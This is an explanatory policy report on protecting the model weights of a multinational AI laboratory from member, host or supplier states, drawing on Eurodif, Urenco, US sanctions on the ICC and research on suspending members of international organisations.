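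If a fire destroyed one government's share, or a hostile government refused to use its own, the other eight could still open the model. After expelling a founder, they would need to encrypt the weights with a new key and issue new shares. They would also have to destroy their old shares, because the expelled state might have kept a copy of the old encrypted model and could later open it by persuading or hacking five of the others.

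### The model has to be unlocked to be used

Encryption protects a model in storage much better than a model in use. To answer a question, chips multiply the user's input by the model's unencrypted weights. Training exposes the weights even more, because they change at every step and the computers must keep reading and rewriting them for months. Once six founders had approved the use of a model, thousands of chips in the United States might hold unencrypted weights all day. A contractor's engineer or the host's security service could try to copy the weights from those chips without asking anyone for a key.

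Mathematicians have found ways to compute directly on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for the largest models. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps its data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. The chip also produces a signed statement of which software it is running. Each founder could set its computers to release its share of the key only to chips running software that all the founders had inspected. An operator in the building could then use the model but, in theory, not copy it.

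This protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the servers. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted cryptographic keys from software running inside the protected area on AMD machines, and obtained the secret keys that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine. The Intel keys let them fake the statements that the founders would be relying on, including those for a server's Nvidia AI chips. A host government could open the servers whenever it chose, and chipmakers generally do not promise to resist attackers with that kind of access.

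Other work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the locks are still at an early stage. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed security features in AI chips and separate monitoring devices, and found that many of these technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined attackers. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence also leaves out such switches. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

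Better hardware could make theft slower and easier to detect. Engineers might seal the chips in cases that erase the chips' keys if opened, and inspectors from several countries could check the seals. But the host would still control the power, the doors and the police, and once the inspectors had gone, it could take as long as it needed to attack the hardware. If the contractor's staff were its citizens, it could also order them to explain how the model worked or to train another one.

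The founders could reduce their dependence on any single host by dividing the model. A large model processes text through a series of layers, so the first half could run in the United States and the second half in Europe or Japan. No site would then hold all the weights. The two halves would have to exchange data for every token (a word or part of a word) the model produced. With a round trip of 80 milliseconds across the Atlantic, an answer of 1,300 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words, would take nearly two minutes longer. That delay might be acceptable for scientific research, though training would slow down much more. A host that seized its half would still have to rebuild the missing layers, though this would probably cost less than training a whole model again.

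## When the threat comes from the host or the supplier

Splitting a key among nine governments would stop any one of them from unlocking a stored model, but it would not keep the host's police out of the data centre. International organisations try to restrain their hosts through treaties, but have few ways to enforce them. A supplier state can do similar damage from a distance, even if it never joined the institution. The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide, but it is now cutting the court off from American banks and technology companies.

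### What a host state promises

An organisation usually signs a headquarters agreement with the country where it has its offices. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States allows American police and officials to enter its New York headquarters only with the Secretary-General's consent. A separate convention protects the UN's archives and property from search and seizure, and its staff from prosecution for their official work. The United States also promised not to obstruct delegates on their way to the UN, however bad its relations with their governments.

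If the two sides disagree about the agreement, either can ask for arbitration. The UN tried this in 1988, when the United States used a new anti-terrorism law to try to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission in New York. The International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to accept arbitration, but none took place. The mission stayed open because an American judge ruled that the law did not apply to it.

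The UN has had less success with visas. In late 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak. In August 2025 the United States denied or revoked the visas of President Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 other Palestinian officials before the Assembly's annual meeting, citing national security. The Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

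The ICC's members decided on 28 September to move their 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague because American sanctions and visa rules might have kept out court officials, some delegates and campaigners, according to Libnanews' *CPI*. An AI laboratory could not relocate as an assembly can, because its data centre would have taken years to build. If the host refused visas to foreign engineers, its own citizens would soon be running the machines.

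A headquarters agreement would still be useful to an AI laboratory. If police may enter only with the director's consent, a raid without it is an obvious breach, and the other members can agree in advance how to respond. The founders could also require the host to write the agreement into its own law, so that a local judge could enforce it as the American judge did in 1988. Immunity needs more care, because it might protect an engineer who copied a model. The UN's Secretary-General must waive a staff member's immunity if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. A laboratory could let an independent panel decide when to waive immunity, since a director under a member state's control might refuse.

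### Eurodif: a share in a plant that would not deliver

Iran had a share in a joint uranium enrichment plant abroad but could not get the enriched uranium. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations. Sweden soon dropped out, and in 1975 Iran, then ruled by the Shah, acquired an indirect 10% stake through a company it owned jointly with the French. Iran lent about $1 billion towards the plant at Tricastin in southern France and expected to buy a tenth of the output.

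After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. Eurodif demanded compensation for the cancelled orders, and the French side kept the money while the claims went through the courts. Iran later revived its nuclear plans and asked for its share of the uranium, which France refused to deliver. The two governments reached a final settlement in December 1991. France repaid about $1.6 billion in total, including interest. Iran kept its indirect stake but received no enriched uranium.

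Iran was partly responsible, because it had cancelled its orders first. But both sides had claims, and France could wait because it had the plant, the uranium and the money. France did not have to expel Iran or win a vote. Iran remained a shareholder throughout but still could not get the uranium out of Tricastin.

A partner in an AI laboratory would be even worse off after a twelve-year dispute, because a refund would not make up for missing several generations of models. The founders could ask the host to place a large deposit with a bank in another country, and let a neutral panel pay it out within weeks if the host cut off a partner in good standing. The host could still refuse to restore access, but it would lose the deposit.

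However, they should be careful about promising access in all circumstances. Many governments were probably relieved that revolutionary Iran received no uranium from France, and a laboratory's members might one day feel the same about denying access to a partner that had come under new control. A panel should be able to approve a refusal on safety grounds, as long as the host does not judge its own case. But refusal also has a downside, since Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel and must enrich its own uranium.

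### Urenco: a leak through a contractor

In March 1970, the Netherlands, West Germany and the United Kingdom signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop a different method together, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in fast centrifuges. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises their company, Urenco. The committee must agree unanimously on matters such as security rules and the transfer of technology to outsiders, so any one government can stop the other two from sharing a centrifuge design.

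A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained the designs without the committee's approval. In 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the plant at Almelo, and in late 1974 he spent just over two weeks there translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned his superiors. The Dutch security service was watching Khan by 1975, and that autumn FDO moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan in December and did not come back.

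Khan left with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could follow his activities.

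The Dutch government was careless with secrets that belonged partly to its partners, since some of the documents were German, but there is no sign that it wanted Pakistan to have the designs. The other two governments could not have punished it through the Joint Committee, where the Netherlands had a veto, and a penalty would not have brought the drawings back. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran, which got no uranium from Eurodif, built its first centrifuges from designs derived from those leaked at Urenco.

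An AI laboratory would have contractors too, including chip suppliers, cloud companies and firms that maintain its cooling systems. Its security rules should cover them, and inspectors from other member states should check that they do. If a member's security service suspects an employee, it should have to tell the laboratory's security office within days. Intelligence services will dislike this rule because it could expose their sources. But if Lubbers was right, one member state and an outside ally decided how much risk to take with technology that two other governments also owned.

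Outsiders now get Urenco's technology in a safer form. The replacement for the Eurodif plant at Tricastin uses Urenco-designed centrifuges that arrive as sealed units, so the French operator can run them without learning how to make them. The proposed European laboratory would likewise keep its most dangerous models on its own servers. But an AI laboratory would have less time than Urenco's partners had to respond to a security failure. Pakistan needed years to turn drawings into a working plant, while a copied model runs as soon as someone loads it onto enough chips.

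### How a non-member put pressure on a court

France had Iran's uranium on its own soil. The United States has no such hold on the ICC, which is based in the Netherlands and has 125 member states. But the court needs banking, insurance and software, and many of the companies that provide them are American or depend on American business.

The dispute is about who the court may prosecute. It can try anyone for atrocities committed on a member's territory, including citizens of countries that never joined. The United States objects to this, especially since the court looked into the conduct of American forces in Afghanistan and issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) sets out the legal argument. The American position rests on the old principle that no state has to answer to an international body without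 its consent. The court's supporters reply that any state may try foreigners for such crimes, so a group of states may give that power to a joint court.

An AI agency could easily end up in the same argument. Suppose it inspected an American company's data centre in Brazil, a member state. Brazil could plainly inspect the building, and it could ask the agency to do so on its behalf. The United States might still see this as a foreign body reading an American company's secrets. Even if the agency won the legal argument, it would still depend on the United States for chips the following year.

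In February 2025, President Trump signed an order that lets the government freeze the assets of people who help the International Criminal Court pursue Americans or certain allies, and forbids Americans to deal with those people. The government first sanctioned Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor at the time, and later sanctioned judges and other officials. In August 2026, the US Treasury also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026).

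Sanctions like these affect people outside the United States. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost credit cards issued by banks in the Netherlands and Canada. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, cannot use any Visa or Mastercard, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Banks outside American jurisdiction comply because they could otherwise lose their own access to the American banking system, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026).

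### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan had lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss email service (recounted in JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*). Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the International Criminal Court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

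That answer did not make clear who had disconnected him. In February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court made the decision in response to the sanction and that Microsoft did not end any service (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). An MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction and the prosecutor had been cut off as a result. Milward answered "We did", and added that the court can switch its own users on and off.

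The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. Microsoft denies cutting off the whole court, and the Associated Press had reported that one man lost his account. If Milward is right, the court disconnected its own prosecutor after talks with a supplier that had to obey American law. Either way, the prosecutor lost his account because of American sanctions. An AI laboratory could face the same choice if a cloud company said it could keep serving the laboratory only if the laboratory closed a sanctioned director's account.

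The court then began replacing Microsoft, and by September 2026 it was using openDesk, a German package of open-source office programs, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It had also paid salaries months in advance and found temporary arrangements for banking and health insurance. TASS reported that the court's draft budget for 2027 planned over €1 million for keeping its computer systems running, including the move to services outside American jurisdiction. Changing office software is affordable, at least for an organisation of this size that starts early.

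### The whole court on the list

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC itself. The measures cut it off from dollars, American banks and American technology companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The Treasury softened the immediate effect with four licences, described in Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026).

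| Licence | What it allows |
|---|---|
| General License 13 | Maintaining or winding down the court's operations and contracts, including salaries and members' contributions, until 7 April 2027 |
| General License 14 | Certain telecommunications, internet communication and business software |
| General License 15 | Certain pension payments |
| General License 16 | Transactions needed to keep nine people in detention |

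The State Department says that the first licence gives member states time to meet American concerns, and that it may adjust the licence depending on their progress. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum. The arrangement is also a good way to divide the members, because each can see what the court will lose in April and has several months to urge the others to compromise.

Some members seem tempted to make concessions to the United States. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* reports that talking points circulating among diplomats included ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state, and that seven countries have announced their withdrawal over the past year. When the assembly opened on 30 November, however, diplomats expected no agreement on reforms (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). An amendment needs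 approval from two-thirds of the members and then ratification, and the first vote could come no earlier than December 2027. The licence would have expired eight months earlier, so before it expires the members can offer the United States little more than a promise.

Other members are trying to keep the court running. Japan, its largest contributor, paid its dues early. Diplomats have discussed letting the European Central Bank handle the court's money, and hope for a solution by mid-February. The Netherlands and others are also considering using the European Union's blocking statute, which the Dutch foreign minister called the "nuclear option". The statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions.

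The EU's blocking statute may offer less protection than its name suggests. The EU used it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran after the United States left the nuclear deal, but many large European companies pulled out of Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. A bank caught between the statute and American sanctions might stop serving the court and give some other reason. Accounts at a central bank look more promising, since a central bank has no New York branch to protect and no shareholders to answer to, though it too deals in dollars.

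So far the sanctions have not stopped the court. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, opened on the first day of the assembly. But one project to provide medical care for victims fell more than a year behind after a partner organisation withdrew because of the sanctions. The sanctions will be harder for the court to withstand if the United States lets the main licence expire in April.

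### Chips are harder to replace than email

An AI laboratory could switch to other office software, as the ICC did. Replacing its chip supplier would be much harder, because American firms design most of the leading chips and the main alternatives come from China. Switching from American to Chinese chips might only expose the laboratory to pressure from the Chinese government instead of the American one.

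A government can hurt the laboratory sooner if the laboratory rents its chips than if it owns them. A cloud company can end access the same day, and the laboratory's models may be on the company's machines when it does. Chips that the laboratory owns will keep working after the supplier stops selling to it, although it may lose repairs and software updates.

How long a laboratory could stay competitive after losing its chip supply depends on how quickly others expand. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a late-2025 proposal with contributors from Oxford and elsewhere, assumes that the cost of the leading computer cluster grows 1.9 times a year. If a laboratory matched the leader when its supply ended, its cluster would be worth about 53% of the leader's after one year, 28% after two and 15% after three. It would fall behind even faster in computing power, because newer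 chips do more work per dollar. It would have perhaps a year to find another supplier or settle the dispute before it stopped being a serious competitor.

Stockpiling chips would gain the laboratory some time, as paying salaries early did for the court. But chips lose value faster than money does, and a laboratory that bought two years of hardware in advance would be training on old machines by the end of the second year. A reserve of spare parts for the chips it already owns would be cheaper and probably more useful.

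Milward and others think the supplier's own interests offer some protection. He told the MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long, and that technology is one of America's greatest exports. He also offered practical safeguards, such as a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run some tasks while disconnected, and a commitment to defend government customers in American courts. Peter Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown University, sees the software licence for the ICC as a sign that the American government also worries about losing customers. He thinks the government wants to avoid strengthening Europe's movement for "digital sovereignty".

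This probably holds for ordinary office software in friendly countries. It is a weaker protection for a laboratory whose purpose is to compete with American AI companies. The supplier state would lose some sales, but it would also slow a rival and could present the cutoff as a security measure.

The members could look for leverage of their own. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs, and Japan and Germany supply other essential parts and materials. If these countries belonged to the laboratory, the United States would have to consider what they might withhold in return. They would hesitate to withhold supplies, since their companies would lose their largest customers, and an American government might doubt that they would do it. The threat would be more believable if the founders agreed on it before any dispute began.

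### What the Oxford blueprint recommends

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle-sized economies should build advanced models together so they don't have to depend on the United States or China. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. In October 2025, the six G7 members other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, while the United States had more than a million.

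The blueprint advises minimising the use of compute that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign entities. The ownership condition covers cases that the location condition would miss, such as an American company's data centre in Germany. German courts protect that building, but its owner must obey American sanctions. The blueprint warns that a foreign provider could fail to protect data and algorithms, insert weaknesses, manipulate a model's behaviour or cut off access in a crisis.

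The partnership could begin by renting chips, but Abecassis and colleagues think this would create serious vulnerabilities over time. The founders could make the transition safer by keeping the most valuable weights off rented machines from the start. They could also set a date after which the laboratory may rent chips only for less important work, since such temporary arrangements tend to last.

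The laboratory would still depend on its chip supplier if it followed this advice. According to a note in the blueprint, its plans assume continued access to hardware, much of it from American companies, and reducing this dependence would require separate investment in chipmaking. The five "gigafactories" the plans rely on, large European data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each, would be full of imported hardware. Owning these centres would still be a substantial benefit, because any loss of access would be gradual rather than sudden.

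The blueprint has no rule for a member state that misbehaves. It recommends quick decisions, protection for trade secrets, and different levels of participation that take national security risks into account, but it does not mention suspension, expulsion or what happens if a host seizes a site. The omission is understandable in a short memo arguing that the project is feasible. But its advice on compute treats a member's territory as safe, even though Iran's uranium was in the territory of a fellow shareholder and the designs A. Q. Khan took were in a founding member state.

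The founders could apply the blueprint's test to members as well. For each site, they could ask who owns the building and the chips, which government could give orders to the owner, and how much the laboratory would lose if that government turned against it. Forethought's plan would put half of the compute in the United States, and an American company would probably do the training. The US government could therefore do most of the damage, even though every party was a member.

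### How many sites?

Eurodif had one plant, so one government could withhold the whole output. Urenco has plants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, and none of the three countries can shut the others out by closing its own plant. Spreading an AI laboratory over several countries would give it the same protection, but each additional site would need its own guards, engineers and power supply, and would give thieves another target.

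In this example, a laboratory divides its chips equally between its sites and keeps a complete copy of its best model at each. Each year, there is a 3% chance that someone steals the model from any given site, independent of the other sites. Securing each site costs €50 million a year.

| Sites | Computing power left if one host seizes its site | Chance of a theft within a year | Yearly cost of security |
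|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | €50m |
| 2 | 50% | 6% | €100m |
| 3 | 67% | 9% | €150m |
| 5 | 80% | 14% | €250m |
| 9 | 89% | 24% | €450m |

The second site adds far more protection than any later one. It protects half of the computing power from a seizure and raises the chance of theft by about three percentage points. Going from five sites to nine protects another nine percentage points of the computing power but raises the chance of theft by ten. The real risks are unknown, but the pattern would be similar with other figures, so a few sites seem better than one in every member state. Abecassis and colleagues also recommend a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, but because researchers work better when enough of them are in one place and concentrated compute still performs better.

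The calculation assumes that thefts are independent, which is too simple. If all the sites use the same software or contractor, one flaw could expose every copy, and adding sites would matter less than fixing the flaw. Hosts also differ, so a fourth site in a country with strong courts and careful security might be safer than the first three.

Dispersal protects the project only if each site can carry on without the others. CERN's main accelerator lies under both France and Switzerland, so either host could stop it. Two data centres that had to work together on every training run would be equally vulnerable, and so would a model split between them. Each site should therefore be able to train on its own, even if training takes longer.

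The laboratory could also spread its chips more widely than its weights. It might keep the full model at two or three sites and use the rest for work that does not need it, such as preparing data, testing smaller models or checking experiments. If nine sites held chips but only three held the model, the chance of theft in the example would be 9% a year instead of 24%. If one of the other six were seized, the laboratory would lose a ninth of its computing power but none of its secrets. However, the sites with the model would be the main targets for theft and seizure, and every government would want to host one.

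## How often organisations suspend members, and whether it works

Famous cases such as Russia's and Syria's may not be typical. Two political scientists, Inken von Borzyskowski of Oxford and Felicity Vabulas of Pepperdine University, have therefore gathered every case they could find of a state leaving an international organisation or losing its rights in one. Their work suggests that suspension is rare, usually follows a coup or abuses at home, and seldom changes how a government rules. They do not list theft of technology among the offences, so only some of their findings apply to an AI institution.

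### About one suspension a year

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) records 488 exits since 1914, across 534 organisations and 198 countries. States chose to leave in 387 of these cases, and most of the rest were suspensions. A draft paper, *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), records 104 suspensions between 1939 and 2022, excluding those for unpaid dues. That is little more than one a year across all international organisations.

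The study counts any temporary loss of membership rights as a suspension. No common register exists, so its data come from a database of more than 33,000 news sources and from organisations' websites and archives. This search should catch any suspension that made the news, but would probably miss a quieter penalty, such as a laboratory cancelling a few engineers' passes. The definition also treats losing a vote the same as losing all membership rights.

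Most organisations' charters have no rule for suspending a member. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014) examined the charters of 229 organisations and found a suspension rule in 77 (34%). Only 18 of those 77 charters also contained a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those 18 organisations had ever suspended a member for breaking that commitment.

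Organisations have sometimes suspended members without a rule that provides for it. The Caribbean Community suspended Haiti in 2004, after the removal of the country's elected president. But a government with valuable secrets at stake would be more likely to challenge such a suspension than Haiti's interim government was, and an AI laboratory might have to let that government keep its access during the dispute.

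### Mostly coups and abuses at home

The 2014 paper reports 95 suspensions since the Second World War. Of these, 53 were for what political scientists call backsliding, which includes coups, rigged elections and human rights abuses. The rest were for offences such as unpaid dues or military intervention abroad.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a coup is easier to punish than most offences because it happens on a known date and the country can reverse it alone. Economic and security disputes involve several countries, which tend to negotiate or go to arbitration instead. The African Union suspended four countries between 2000 and 2007 and ten between 2008 and 2013.

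Defending democracy is not the only reason organisations suspend members. *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* (Hellquist and Palestini, 2020) introduces case studies of regional organisations, including some whose members are mostly authoritarian. The Arab League, for example, suspended Libya and Syria in 2011. Perhaps even authoritarian governments can agree to punish a coup because each fears one.

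Members of an AI laboratory would share a similar interest in punishing leaks, since a theft by one would harm the others. But soldiers who stage a coup usually announce it on television, whereas a government that copied model weights would deny it.

The laboratory could still borrow the rule on coups. If army officers overthrew a member's government, they would take over its passwords, its seat on the council and its share of any decryption key. The treaty could freeze that member's access automatically until the other members decided which government to deal with. Because the freeze would not require proof that the new rulers had stolen anything, it would begin before they had much time to do so.

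### Who escapes suspension

Members tend to shield geopolitically important states from suspension, above all those with large oil reserves, according to the summary of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's study of 1980 to 2010 in *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?*. Suspensions are also less common in larger organisations and where voting rules give more states a chance to block them.

The 2014 paper, which uses data from 1980 to 2007, likewise found that organisations more often suspend weaker states, as well as repeat offenders and those guilty of the worst abuses. Punishing a powerful state is risky because it may take its money elsewhere. US allies also appeared to escape suspension more often for human rights offences, but the difference was not statistically significant and may have been chance.

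These studies end before 2022, when the Council of Europe expelled Russia. The expulsion shows that power does not always protect a member. Burmester and von Borzyskowski note in *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations* that researchers know much less about how organisations excluded Russia than about the West's economic sanctions.

Supplying chips could protect a member of an AI institution, as oil has protected members of other organisations. If one country supplied most of the laboratory's hardware, its partners would have good reason to overlook a small breach, and perhaps a large one. The finding on voting rules is more encouraging, because founders can choose the rules. A laboratory with nine members and no requirement for unanimity should be able to act more easily than the African Union, which had 54 members in 2013.

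### What suspension costs a government

The 2024 draft measures the harm to suspended states using a private firm's ratings for investors. The firm scores each country's political risk from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less risk. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compared each country's scores from 1984 to 2017, allowing for recent coups, wars and declines in human rights. Suspension was associated with a drop of 2.7 points in the political risk score and 0.28 points in a narrower score, out of 12, for the safety of investments.

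A second model accounted for the fact that organisations normally suspend only states that have broken a rule. In that model, the drop in the political risk score remained, but the drop in the investment score was no longer statistically significant. The effects appeared only in the poorer half of countries, and autocracies showed no clear effect.

Suspension also tended to come before sanctions by others. In April 2012 three organisations suspended Guinea-Bissau after a coup, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions the following month.

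Even these modest estimates may be too high. The study records whether a coup happened, but not how violent it was. Organisations are more likely to suspend the worst offenders, so investors and the Security Council may have been reacting partly to the violence rather than to the suspension.

The draft found no sign that suspended states became more democratic, held elections sooner or were less likely to have a civil war. Their human rights records were worse, though the crisis that led to the suspension probably explains this better than the suspension itself does. There was no good data on smaller steps, such as lifting a curfew or appointing a transitional government, so suspension may still achieve some of these.

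A rich government deciding whether to copy an AI model would care far more about losing computing time and access to the next model than about losing three points on a risk index. Research on suspension includes almost nothing about the loss of such resources.

### The Commonwealth's record

The Commonwealth, an association mainly of former British territories, has suspended several members more than once. It controls little that its members need, so its record shows what disapproval can achieve without much financial pressure.

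| Country | Reason for suspension | Suspended | Outcome | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Military government executed activists | 1995 | Returned in 1999 | About 3½ years |
| Pakistan | Coup | 1999 | Returned in 2004 | About 4½ years |
| Pakistan | Emergency rule | 2007 | Returned in 2008 | About 6 months |
| Fiji | Coup | 2000 | Returned in 2001 | About 18 months |
| Fiji | Coup | 2006 | Returned in 2014 | Nearly 8 years |
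| Zimbabwe | Violent and unfair presidential election | 2002 | Left in 2003 | About 21 months |

Five of the six suspensions ended with the country's return, but that doesn't necessarily mean suspension worked. Nigeria's military ruler, Sani Abacha, died in 1998, and his successor handed power to an elected president the next year. Pakistan returned in 2004 while Pervez Musharraf, who had led the coup, was still both president and head of the army. Fiji's coup leader, Frank Bainimarama, won the 2014 election and stayed in office.

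The suspensions may have encouraged these governments to hold elections, and the Commonwealth could offer full membership in return. But the suspensions did not remove either coup leader, and Fiji had another coup five years after its first suspension ended.

Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, took his country out of the Commonwealth in December 2003, after the other leaders extended its suspension. He remained in power until 2017. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, he threatened in 2013 to withdraw Zimbabwe from the Southern African Development Community when it pressed him to postpone an election.

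### States that leave before the vote

Governments can avoid the embarrassment of suspension by leaving first, as Greece did at the Council of Europe. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 after being warned that it might be suspended. South Africa announced in 1963 that it was leaving the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, when African members were trying to take away its vote, and rejoined thirty years later as apartheid was ending. More recently, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS when African organisations had already suspended them over coups, and formed their own alliance.

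About half of the states that leave an organisation eventually return, according to the 2026 brief, while a 2024 study by the same two researchers gives 40%. Both figures cover withdrawals for any reason, so they do not measure how often suspension brings a state back.

The brief also estimates that governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States announced that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore advise the other members to negotiate during the waiting period. An AI laboratory could do so safely only if a departing member lost its rights as soon as it gave notice, as at Intelsat.

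Suspension records give a distorted picture because they leave out governments that quit before they can be suspended and governments that the threat deters from breaking the rules. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to break a rule. The threat of suspension deters 70, ten leave before the vote, and the organisation suspends the other 20, of which four later comply. Now suppose only 30 governments are tempted and the threat deters none. Again ten leave, the organisation suspends 20, and four of those comply. Researchers who look only at suspensions will find a success rate of 20% in both cases, although the threat prevented 70 offences in the first and none in the second.

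Reinstatement can make suspension look more effective than it is, because a government may have changed for other reasons, as Nigeria's did. A low success rate is still only weak evidence that an AI institution should do without penalties. But a penalty can deter a leak only if the government expects to be caught.

### Whether an organisation survives losing a member

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. It counts an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, closed its secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting. By that test, 136 died. The paper uses survival analysis to estimate whether an organisation was more likely to die in the year after a member announced it would leave.

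An average withdrawal had no clear effect on an organisation's risk of dying soon afterwards, but such deaths are rare and the estimate is imprecise. The published coefficient and margin of error are compatible with a risk anywhere from less than half the usual level to about six times that level. When a founding member left, the risk was about five times as high, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 20 times. Sometimes founders probably left because the organisation was already failing, as with the Warsaw Pact at the end of the Cold War.

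Organisations seemed more likely to survive if an economically powerful member left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock can lead to reforms or bring the other members together. When the United States withdrew from the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Denmark and Switzerland offered extra money. But its recovery did not last. Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017.

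This result deserves caution. Powerful members left 51 organisations, and only five of those died. The model estimates that the risk after such a departure is practically zero, but these models tend to give that estimate when no deaths happen to fall in the year they examine. The study also found that organisations did better when the departing state came back, but this may partly be because a state can return only to an organisation that still exists.

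An AI laboratory would differ from most of the organisations in the study, since it might have only a handful of members, all of them founders. The researchers excluded two organisations that had five or fewer members when they died after recent withdrawals, because a withdrawal from such a small organisation can amount to its death. The same could be true of a laboratory run by five governments.

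An international AI laboratory would probably depend on one member's supplies. Australia mined 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association. Other important members left too, money ran short, and the association closed later that decade. A laboratory that relied on American chips might be just as vulnerable if the United States left.

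The United States has left and rejoined the UN's cultural organisation, UNESCO, twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. UNESCO kept operating during the first absence, which lasted about twenty years. An AI laboratory that lost its main supply of chips could not wait nearly that long for it to resume.
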